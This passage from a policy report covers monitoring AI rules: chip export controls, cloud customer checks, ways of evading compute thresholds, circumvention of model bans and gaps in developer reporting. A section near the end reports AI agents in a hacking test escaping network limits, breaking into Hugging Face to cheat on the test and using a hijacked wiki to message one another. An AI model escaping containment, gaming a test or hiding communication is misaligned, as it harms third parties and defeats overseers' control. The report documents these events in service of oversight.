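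The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore finds it unclear whether existing law authorises the whole rule. BIS maintains that an older licence requirement already applied when a company of this kind used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster calls some of the agency's statements about past deals contestable.

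The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports, which should give the agency regular data on shipments it would otherwise not see. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister has announced that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. An authority with both figures could check every site in the country with the same comparison that exposed OBON.

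### Checking cloud customers

The US rule depends on suppliers knowing who rents from the data centres they supply. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects exporters to keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the matter before going ahead. WilmerHale goes further and reads the rule as presuming that the exporter knows of a violation in that case. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register had already made customer checks a condition of some chip sales to China.

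Such checks fail when a front company hides the real customer, or when a customer divides its work among several providers and looks small to each. Kryś and colleagues think the second would be hard to detect unless cloud companies share information, and in 2025 they found that work on such checks was moving too slowly. Hyperdimensional's 2024 essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* is harsher. It argues that checking every cloud customer would be a massive burden, so lawmakers limit the checks to large customers, and anyone who wants to avoid them can then see how much computing they can use without being checked.

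The usual answer is for every large provider to report to one public body, which can add up each customer's use across providers. Rival cloud companies then don't have to exchange customer lists. This reporting doesn't help when a customer uses a different front company at each provider, so ownership checks matter as much as totals.

**Privacy.** A provider might have to look at customers' data or code to find out what they are training, and some of it may be confidential business or medical data. An identity check avoids this because it needs only a name, an owner, a number of chips and a length of time to establish who should answer questions. Those details still reveal something about a company's plans, so the authority needs limits on who can see them and how long it keeps them. Privacy is harder to protect if the authority also wants to know whether the customer is training or running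 a model. The provider would then have to analyse patterns of use, which is more intrusive than reading an invoice but much less so than reading the data.

Identity checks also cost little for customers of this size. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, 750 H100s cost about $13 million a year to rent, so even a check costing several thousand dollars would add less than 0.1% to the bill. The cost is harder to justify for small customers, and it rises if a provider has to investigate its customers' customers, which WilmerHale thinks the new US rule may require. Hyperdimensional also notes that a cloud company can't know what a model will be capable of before it is trained. A duty based on who the customer is and how much computing it rents wouldn't require the company to guess.

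### Many small sites

Rahman's modelling study found that a developer could exceed existing compute thresholds by spreading training over many small sites, though this would cost more than using one large site. The study also rates ways to prevent this by how well each would work if a government adopted it and how much it would burden everyone else.

| Measure | Against private developers | Against states | Burden on others |
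|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit on unregistered hardware | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends the first four and rejects the last two. He rates speed caps well against private developers only if a government could impose them, which would mean slowing ordinary broadband to far below its present speed. He rates traffic monitoring poorly because most traffic is encrypted, so an observer sees only how much data moves and where, which would not reliably reveal the training.

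Spreading the work wastes computing power, so the developer needs more chips in total, and a large number of missing chips is more likely to show up in a register. The memory limit deals with a weakness in existing and proposed reporting rules for clusters, which count only processing speed. Chips of similar speed can have very different amounts of memory, and memory limits how large a model a site can handle. Rahman would require registration above a set level of either speed or memory. In the model, this raises the cost of exceeding the EU's threshold by about half, and the developer needs about five times as many sites for an AI model of the same quality. Ordinary research computers would stay well below the limit.

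Spreading an operation over more sites takes more staff, any of whom could report it. Rahman suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. By spring 2026 the Senate had passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would apply the same approach to chip exports. Whistleblowing is much less effective against a state that can punish its own citizens for talking to a foreign authority.

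Financial investigators already look for people who split a large payment into small ones to avoid a bank's reporting duty, and Rahman thinks the same methods could find large hardware purchases that have been split up. That is plausible for companies in market economies, but records of smuggled chips are sparser.

Inspections can expose a whole network, since evidence at one site may lead to the others. The United States and Russia set a precedent by inspecting each other's nuclear facilities at short notice, up to 18 times a year. But inspections depend on independent, honest inspectors. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to accept visits, and that local salespeople, who benefit from further sales, often carry them out. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly used a hair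 dryer to remove labels from real servers, then put the labels on dummies.

Most of these ratings are Rahman's judgement. The model estimated costs, not the chance that a witness would come forward. The cost estimates also involve a lot of extrapolation. The largest published training run of this type used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a hundredth of what some of the modelled runs would need, and several of the model's key values come from much smaller experiments than that. The model also assumes that the developer never runs out of fresh training text. Actual results could be better or worse than it predicts. Rahman is confident that spread-out training could pass existing thresholds but much less sure of the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP.

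### Why one source is not enough

Suppose an authority screens 500 large cloud customers, 10 of whom are concealing a training run that a rule covers. Its test catches 90% of the concealed runs and wrongly flags 5% of honest customers. The authority will find 9 of the 10 but also flag about 25 honest customers, so nearly three-quarters of the 34 flagged customers will have done nothing wrong.

The test is as accurate as before, but honest customers outnumber dishonest ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high detection rate among the dishonest ones. If only two customers were hiding something, the same test would probably find both but still flag 25 honest companies, and fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

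A second test of the same quality, run only on the 34, would keep about 8 of the 9 real cases and only one of the 25 false alarms. Even a poor second source helps a good deal. If it caught 60% of real cases and wrongly flagged 10% of honest companies, about five real cases and two or three false alarms would remain. But about four of the nine real cases would drop off the list, so a company that only the first source flags may still be a real case.

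The calculation works only if the two sources are wrong for different reasons. A cloud company's bill and its log of chip use come from the same systems, and an honest customer that ran a weather simulation on thousands of chips for three months would look suspicious in both. Power records from another company, or a visit to the customer, would be a better second source. Checks for smuggling also need separate sources. Dummy servers with genuine labels may satisfy an inspector, but the buyer may still lack the data-centre space or electricity that the real ones would have needed.

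## Tracking other routes to a restricted model

Chip controls affect who can build a powerful model. When a government or company restricts a finished model instead, the model usually keeps running somewhere, and people who lose access may look for another way to reach it or for a similar model. These users leave much less evidence than data centres do, mostly in records that private companies keep for other purposes.

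A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user appear to be in another country by sending their internet traffic through a server there. VPNs are the best-known route around a national restriction, but a monitor should track at least four others.

| Route | Trace | Who holds the data | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection through another country | VPN searches, daily users of VPN apps, unusual growth in visitors from abroad | Search engines, app-data firms, the model's developer | People use VPNs for many reasons, and a search is not use |
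| Reseller or shared account | Groups of accounts with common payment details or similar requests | Developer, payment companies | Covers only detected accounts, and honest offices also share accounts |
| Cloud platform, or a product built on the model | Bills by model and customer country | Cloud and software companies | One business customer may have thousands of users, and its billing address may be abroad |
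| Downloadable model | Download counts | Hosting platforms | Software downloads the same file repeatedly, and nobody counts private copies |
| Rival service | Visits, app downloads, subscriptions | Web-traffic firms, app stores, the rival | Rivals also grow for other reasons |

Web-traffic figures can also overstate use just after a restriction starts. *No Easy Way Out* (2023), a study of the harassment forum Kiwi Farms, found that a commercial traffic service showed visits to the forum while it was offline, presumably because the service counted failed attempts. An authority could likewise count people who reached only a notice that the model was unavailable.

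People can still reach a restricted model through VPNs, resellers and cloud platforms, or they can replace it with downloadable models and rival services. A monitor should count the two groups separately because their significance depends on why the model was restricted. If a regulator blocks a service for mishandling personal data, moving to a lawful rival solves the problem. But if a government restricts a model because it can help with cyberattacks, an equally capable rival is just as worrying.

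### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and it lifted the ban in late April. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied the ban's effect on programmers using the public activity of over 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used a difference-in-differences design to compare Italians with Austrians, French and Spaniards over the four working days before the ban began and the four after.

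The amount of code Italians produced did not change significantly overall, but users closed fewer issues, which are reported bugs or tasks. The chance of closing one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.4%. People with newer accounts were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. One possible reason is that ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing beginners down.

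Other analyses of the same ban gave different answers. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), the version that the 2024 paper replaced, found that the chance of publishing a software release fell by about half for two working days. That result came from a smaller sample, limited to users who listed an employer or other organisation. Broader measures of output showed no significant change. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated an 8.7% fall in productivity during the first week.

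Output is therefore a poor way to detect substitution. If it doesn't change, people may have got around the ban, switched to another tool or never needed ChatGPT much. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout the ban, as did the rival chatbots Claude and Bard.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for circumvention directly. They used other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. On the first working day, Google's index of interest in VPNs was 52 points above that estimate, and over the week it averaged 21 points above. The index is relative to Italy's total searches, so it can't be converted into a number of people. They also checked Tor, a network that hides users' locations. Use of its unlisted entry points, called bridges, rose by about 10%, while ordinary Tor use barely changed.

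The rise in VPN searches faded within days. People may have found a way in and stopped searching, or they may have given up. Kreitmeir and Raschky could not get daily figures for VPN use. OpenAI was better placed to settle the question because it could have checked how many established Italian accounts suddenly began connecting from abroad.

### VPN use after the UK's age checks

On 25 July 2025 the UK's Online Safety Act began requiring age checks on pornography sites and some other services. The requirement produced some of the best available data on how people respond to a national access restriction, though it isn't a rule about AI models. According to ISPreview, a British broadband news site, the regulator Ofcom reported that daily users of VPN apps doubled to around 1.5 million, then fell to around 1 million by the end of September.

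A doubling to 1.5 million implies a baseline of about 750,000 users. At the end of September, about 250,000 of the extra users remained, a third of the initial rise. If VPN use would have grown by 5% over those two months anyway, the share of the rise that lasted falls to about 28%.

Ofcom could make this comparison because it already had the data. According to Ofcom's *VPN usage monitoring services*, its contract with Apptopia, an app-data company, began on 31 December 2023, nearly 19 months before the checks did. Ofcom had used no other VPN data service before that. If it had bought the data only once VPNs were in the news, it would have had to rely on the supplier's past figures for a baseline.

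Malwarebytes' *VPN use rises following Online Safety Act's age verification controls* (2025) cites a much larger increase from Top10VPN, a company that follows the VPN market. Top10VPN put UK traffic on 25 July at 1,327% above the average of the previous four weeks, and almost 2,000% above it two days later. That is about 14 to 21 times the earlier level, while Ofcom's figure only doubled. Both could be right, because Ofcom's figure includes everyone who already used a VPN, while Top10VPN's probably reflects new interest, which starts from a much lower base.

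Neither figure shows why people were using VPNs. Apptopia combines several data sources in a model, and Ofcom receives only totals for each app, so it can't separate children from adults, or people avoiding an age check from people connecting to work. A count based on apps probably also misses VPNs built into browsers.

Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* found that 32 services completed over 69 million age checks between July and December 2025. This total can't be compared with a daily number of users, because it covers six months and one person can pass several checks. A member of the public asked Ofcom for data comparing the growth of VPNs with the number of people verifying their age, and Ofcom replied that it held none (*Cost, VPN, personal data and the Online Safety Act age verification*). The displaced share can't be calculated from these figures, because nobody knows how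 many people left the regulated route or how many took up a VPN to do so.

Outsiders cannot fully verify the 1.5 million figure either. In *Monitoring of VPN usage under the Online Safety Act*, Ofcom withheld some of its information about how it derived or assessed the figure. Ofcom has since planned to survey families and consult panels of young people, according to TechRadar's *Ofcom weighs "further action" on VPNs following Online Safety Act*. Ofcom can ask survey respondents why they use a VPN, although children may not admit to avoiding a check.

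### Mass account fraud

Some companies restrict their own models by country or customer. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their own models on Claude's answers, a form of distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of the company's terms and regional restrictions.

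VPN Central's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* reports that MiniMax accounted for about 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Some of the access came through resellers. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies using IP addresses, payment patterns and information about individual researchers.

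The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. Over several months, that could look like a busy ordinary customer's use, so per-account limits would catch little. The evidence comes from what the accounts share, such as a payment method or a sudden move to the same new model. MiniMax reportedly switched to new versions of Claude within 24 hours.

Outsiders cannot verify these numbers because Anthropic holds the account records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. The total could understate the distillation, because it includes only accounts that Anthropic detected, or overstate it, because the operators mixed in legitimate requests. A count of exchanges also does not measure how much the rival models improved. An authority could test the claim by asking an auditor to examine a random sample of the accounts, with conversation content removed, and to check their payment details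 with the card companies.

Two independent lists of suspicious accounts would also make it possible to estimate how many fraudulent accounts remain undetected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer flags 600 accounts and a payment company flags 400, with 160 accounts on both lists. The developer found 160 of the payment company's 400, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the fraudulent accounts, there are 600 ÷ 0.4 = 1,500 in total. The two lists contain 840 different accounts, so about 660 remain undetected.

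This method, which ecologists also use to estimate animal populations, assumes that an account's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. Both companies will probably catch the careless operators and miss the careful ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. So it is safer to treat 1,500 as a minimum, provided the lists contain few honest customers.

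### What happened when deepfake sites closed

Restrictions on AI-made sexual images provide the most direct evidence on movement between services. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such images, shut down after losing a service provider.

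*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measures activity on three other sites over 48 weeks. The study names the anonymous forum 4chan but calls the others Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. It compares each section devoted to deepfake pornography with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of the site's other pornographic sections whose activity had followed the same path before the events. The estimated effect is the gap in activity between the section and its control.

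| Site and section | Average weekly gap after 28 April | Statistically distinguishable? |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, AI and fake images | +737 posts, +111 newly active contributors | Yes |
| Website B, AI-generated images | +103 posts, +11 newly active contributors | Yes |
| Website B, fakes | +17 posts | No |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 posts | No |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 posts | Largest gap among 10 boards |

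To judge whether a gap was unusual, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if the events had affected that section instead. With only ten boards to compare on 4chan, the result could not have reached the usual 5% significance level, however large the gap was. They also read a sample of 1,000 opening posts on the 4chan board, and 86% asked for sexual images of someone made without that person's consent.

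These results show that activity elsewhere did not fall, but they are weaker evidence that users moved there from the closed site. MrDeepfakes collected 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, and the gap on Website A alone is more than five times that. The closed site may have been busier towards the end, but its users probably could not account for the whole increase. AI image tools also improved during 2025, which would have raised activity in the AI sections but had little effect on the ordinary pornography used as a comparison.

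Posts on Website A began to exceed the estimate in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. The method also cannot show whether users were anticipating the law or reacting to a British deadline for website operators on 16 March.

Kiwi Farms users, by contrast, moved quickly to channels on the messaging app Telegram when internet providers blocked the forum in August 2022, then returned once it was back. *No Easy Way Out* found little sign that they had moved to a rival forum. People seem more likely to return when the original service reopens, and MrDeepfakes did not reopen.

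### The EU ban on nudification systems

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to the AI Act. It covers systems made for this purpose and those for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Providers can keep a system on the market if it has adequate technical safeguards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

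On the first day of the EU ban, the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation and the publication Indicator reported that the ten most visited "nudification" sites had drawn over 38 million visits worldwide in October, more than six million of them from the EU. Nine were still online when the ban began, and the one that had gone offline was subject to Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). A first-day check is very weak evidence of whether the ban will work, but it gives later counts a baseline.

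The ten sites rely on companies whose records are better than any traffic estimate. According to a press release from the Austrian Green party, Grüne (2026), all ten use Cloudflare (which helps websites stay online), eight accept a Google login, and at least five take payments through firms such as Visa, Mastercard or PayPal. But payment records would miss many users, because five of the sites produced an image for free in the researchers' tests.

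Counting visits to only these ten sites would be a poor measure of the ban's effect. Researchers chose them because they were popular in October, and some popular sites will lose visitors anyway as fashions change, so their traffic may fall even if the ban does nothing. Earlier figures are also an unreliable guide to the trend. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reported over 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025. The increase to 38 million could reflect real growth, a different list of sites or a different way of counting.

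The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found 181 nudify sites, with over 40 million unique visitors a month. People going straight to the site made up 52.4% of traffic to the ten largest, so data from search engines would miss most of it. The institute's earlier *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* found that advertisements often used the names of closed tools to attract people searching for them. Searches for a closed site are therefore worth recording, along with the sites those searches now lead to.

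Some of the likely substitutes aren't websites of this kind at all:

- **General-purpose chatbots.** The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made about three million sexualised images in the eleven days to 8 January 2026, according to 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026). X announced restrictions that month.
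- **Bots in messaging apps.** In 2.8 million Telegram messages from 16 Italian and Spanish groups and channels, 19% of disguised links led to nudifying bots, according to The Decoder's *Nudifying bots, deepfakes and automated archives*. The groups were already sharing intimate images without consent, so the percentage doesn't apply to Telegram as a whole.
- **Downloadable models.** After the model-sharing site Civitai banned deepfakes of real people, users moved about 5,000 such models to Hugging Face, according to investigations cited in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025). Copies already on people's own computers leave no record.

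The Commission can obtain some of the missing data. On the first day of the ban, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were limiting the spread of these apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It made the requests under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, so it needed no new powers to reach companies outside the ban.

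Visitors from outside the EU are a natural comparison group because they account for about five-sixths of visits to the ten sites. If EU visits fall by half and other visits stay level, the ban is the likely cause. But if a site blocks EU visitors and some return through a VPN, they will appear to come from elsewhere, and the comparison will count them twice, as it does with relocated training runs. The authority should also check for a sudden rise in visits from countries where VPN companies have many servers.

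### Combining the traces into one estimate

Adding up every trace would count the same person several times. For example, someone who searches for a VPN, installs an app and then appears in the developer's records as a foreign visitor leaves three traces. For each route, a monitor should choose one trace, use it to estimate how many people take that route, and check the estimate against the other traces.

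Suppose a country restricts a chatbot that a million people use directly each month, and the restriction also covers access through cloud platforms. A month later, 100,000 people with permission still use it directly, so direct use has fallen by 900,000.

| Route | Rise above the baseline | Conversion, with range | People, with range |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN apps | 400,000 users | 50% use them to reach the chatbot (25–60%) | 200,000 (100,000–240,000) |
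| Resellers | 1,500 accounts | 20 people per account (10–40) | 30,000 (15,000–60,000) |
| Downloadable models | 100,000 downloads | 20% represent a new regular user (10–40%) | 20,000 (10,000–40,000) |
| Rival services | 500,000 users | 70% came from the chatbot (50–80%) | 350,000 (250,000–400,000) |
| Total | | | 600,000 (375,000–740,000) |

Some people use more than one route. If a survey finds that people who switched use an average of 1.2 routes, the total of 600,000 cases represents 500,000 people, and the displaced share is 500,000 ÷ 900,000, or 56%. The low and high totals give shares of 35% and 69%. About 230,000 of the cases involve the restricted chatbot itself, and the other 370,000 involve a replacement.

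Most of the uncertainty comes from the conversion rates for VPNs and rival services, so a good survey of those users would narrow the range more than better data on resellers or downloads. Ofcom lacked such a conversion rate. The chatbot's developer can check the survey against its user counts in other countries. If the survey estimate is 200,000 VPN users, those counts should exceed the forecast by about the same number. If the excess is only 80,000, the survey has probably overstated how many people use a VPN to reach the chatbot.

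### Measuring at one week, one month and six months

A single measurement cannot distinguish a temporary spike from lasting substitution, and the most useful data change over time. In the first week, searches and app downloads show that people are reacting. After a month, daily use and payments are more informative, because many subscriptions renew monthly and a second payment means the user chose to stay. By six months, a monitor can see whether people have settled on a rival, but must allow for new models and ordinary growth since the restriction began.

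The persistence of the shift is a simple ratio:

persistence = excess use at six months ÷ excess use at one week

Both figures are measured above the baseline. In the UK, the ratio was about a third after two months, but Ofcom's published figures don't show how much of the remainder persisted until January. In Italy, the ban lasted less than a month, so it provides no evidence about lasting substitution.

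The ratio works badly for routes that grow slowly. On Website B, posts in the AI-generated section were slightly below the estimate until mid-June 2025, then rose sharply until mid-July. A count of posts one month after MrDeepfakes closed would have missed this rise, although the number of newly active contributors rose immediately. Downloadable models may follow the same pattern, since users need time to learn how to run them. For these routes, the monitor should report the size of the excess at each date instead of dividing by a first week in which little happened.

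For the EU ban, the three checks fall on 9 December 2026, 2 January 2027 and 2 June 2027. The January check falls in the holidays, so it should be compared with the same week a year earlier. The baseline should start before July 2026, when the EU published the regulation, because some sites and users may have reacted before October. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January, so the exact scope of the ban may still change after the second check.

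## Finding what developers should have reported and did not

The reporting gap is the difference between what a rule requires developers to report and what the authority receives. A developer can create this gap even when all its activity stays within the rule's scope. Its model may meet every condition for a report, yet the developer sends nothing, reports months late or omits important information.

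To measure how much goes unreported, the authority needs a list of developers who should report, built from sources other than the reports themselves. It then compares the list with the reports it received and sorts the differences.

| Category | What the authority finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | The rule doesn't apply to the model, or doesn't apply yet | A model on the EU market before August 2025 has no training-content summary |
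| Late | The report arrived after the deadline, or hasn't arrived | A quarterly risk summary comes a month after the agreed date |
| Incomplete | The report lacks something the rule requires | A training-content summary names no data sources |
| Wrong | The report contains a false statement | A compute total leaves out post-training |
| Concealed | The developer knew what it owed and held it back | Internal messages show staff agreeing not to report |

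Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to publish their training data summaries, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, so a missing summary may not be overdue yet. Concealment is the only category that requires proof of intent, so an authority should treat an overdue report as late until it has evidence of something worse.

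The AI Act already requires the European Commission to publish a list of the most powerful models, those with systemic risk, and keep it up to date. It is unclear whether the Commission has done so. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes the duty to notify it of such models but mentions no public list. Outsiders can start from Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, but they can't see which developers have notified the Commission.

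### The EU's first information requests

The training-content summary is the easiest report to check from outside because every provider of a general-purpose model must publish one, using a European Commission template. Many had published only a sketchy summary or none at all by August 2026, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that can't be right, because Euractiv and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, both reported the requests on 26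 August.

One set of requests went to developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission enclosed guidance on how to carry out an outside evaluation, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

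The other set, about how companies comply with EU copyright rules, went to developers that had not published a training-content summary or had not answered the Commission's informal questions about copyright.

The copyright questions probably went to about 20 companies. In October, Virkkunen said that about 10 companies had received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright questions, TVN24 reported. Her figures roughly agree with that of the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, who said that more than 30 companies had received the two sets combined, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. Euractiv and Mondaq, however, report that more than 30 companies received the copyright set alone.

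Some of those 20 may have been on the list only for ignoring informal questions, so the figure is not a count of missing summaries. The safety set is an even poorer guide to who had failed to report. Virkkunen said that some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them, and the Commission calls such talks its first tool of choice. A company that received no letter may therefore still have gaps in its reports. OpenAI and Anthropic, which did receive letters, had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

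The Commission hasn't published a list of the recipients because, Regnier said, these were simple requests and talks with all the companies were continuing. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. Outsiders can't follow that process, but they can count how many developers had published a summary by 24 August and count again six months later. The letters might not be the cause of any increase, but outsiders could easily name any developer that was currently required to publish a summary and still hadn't.

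### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. It had removed the safeguards that normally block high-risk actions to see the most the models could do. The test environment had restricted network access, but the agents reached the internet, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test.

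Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026).

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a company blog post". But The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three other organisations, both informed the Commission before the incidents became public. Commission officials were better placed to know, though they had a reason to defend their office. Both accounts could be true if Benifei meant Hugging Face's post of 16 July and the officials meant OpenAI's announcement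 on the 21st. On 23 July, Regnier confirmed that a notification had arrived but did not say when, and the date would show whether the Commission was told first.

Reports of two other incidents involving OpenAI's agents came out in September.

| Incident | Who found it | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | Yes |
| Takeover of a disused German wiki, spring | Outside researchers | Accounts conflict |
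| Activity on RubyGems, a software registry, May | Outside researchers | None by 18 September |

The agents wrote about 18,000 posts on the wiki over two months and used them to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* relays a Reuters report that Regnier had confirmed the filing. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI did not report the wiki incident, and that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems activity and was in contact with OpenAI but had no formal report. The researchers who exposed the RubyGems activity accused the agents of trying to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and that the agents had done harmless tasks there.

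Even if an authority knew the filing date, it could not yet classify the report on the wiki case as late. The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm, but the wiki takeover caused no measurable harm, so neither deadline clearly applies. For companies that haven't signed the code, such as Meta, only the Act's vaguer standard applies.

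Outsiders found all three incidents before the AI Office did, so reporting that depends on developers noticing problems will miss some incidents. The three don't show how many, because the public hears mainly about incidents that outsiders find. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed further cases of misbehaving agents and a new internal procedure for reporting them faster.

### Models that developers use only internally

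Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. It is the widest reporting gap, partly because the legal duty to report it is uncertain. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market, but the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act does not clearly address a test that starts in a closed environment and ends on someone else's servers.

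Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the exemption probably covers it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI did have to report it but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. The Digital SME Alliance, a group representing smaller technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, so its provider had a duty to report serious incidents. That is a good argument for this case, but it would not work if the model chiefly responsible, which OpenAI says it never released, had acted alone.

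The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this doesn't give companies legal certainty. He also argued that the risk starts when the technology exists, not when a company releases it. The legal uncertainty also affects monitoring, because an authority can't classify a missing report until it knows whether the developer had to file one.

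The gap is wider because outsiders have less evidence about internal models. They can test a released model, read its licence and estimate its compute from its price or scores, but they may not know that an internal model exists. Developers also tend to have their strongest models in-house first, as OpenAI did in July, so the models with the fewest reports may be the most dangerous.

The EU's duty to notify may cover more than its duty to report incidents, because it can apply well before release. The Commission could therefore know that a model exists without learning what it did during testing. A monitor can look for missing notifications by recording every unreleased model a company mentions publicly, such as one it credits with a research result. Outsiders can also study internal use directly, as METR did at Anthropic, but only if the company gives them access.

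### California's filings on internal use

California's SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing.

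The office can draw up a calendar of the summaries it should receive. If five developers were on a quarterly schedule, it would expect 15 summaries for the first three quarters of 2026. If it had received only 11, it would check whether the developers had agreed to different schedules that explained the missing four, then ask for any that were still due. The public can't do this, because the summaries are confidential.

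The duty also applies only to models above the law's compute threshold, so Anthropic could use most of its 2026 models internally without having to send the state a summary for any of them.

The frameworks themselves are also disputed. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as evidence that a company will write one document to satisfy the law and keep another "for real". When Anthropic published the compliance framework in December 2025, it said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect what it considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it.

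A company can legally keep a voluntary policy alongside the framework that SB 53 requires, and it may sensibly promise more in the voluntary policy than it wants a court to enforce. But SB 53 forbids false statements about compliance with the required framework, so a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy is probably harder to enforce. A monitor could compare the two texts clause by clause and list every commitment that appears in only one. If the company tightens the voluntary policy but not the required framework, the state's file will become a less and less complete record of what the company does.

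### Estimating how many models are on neither list

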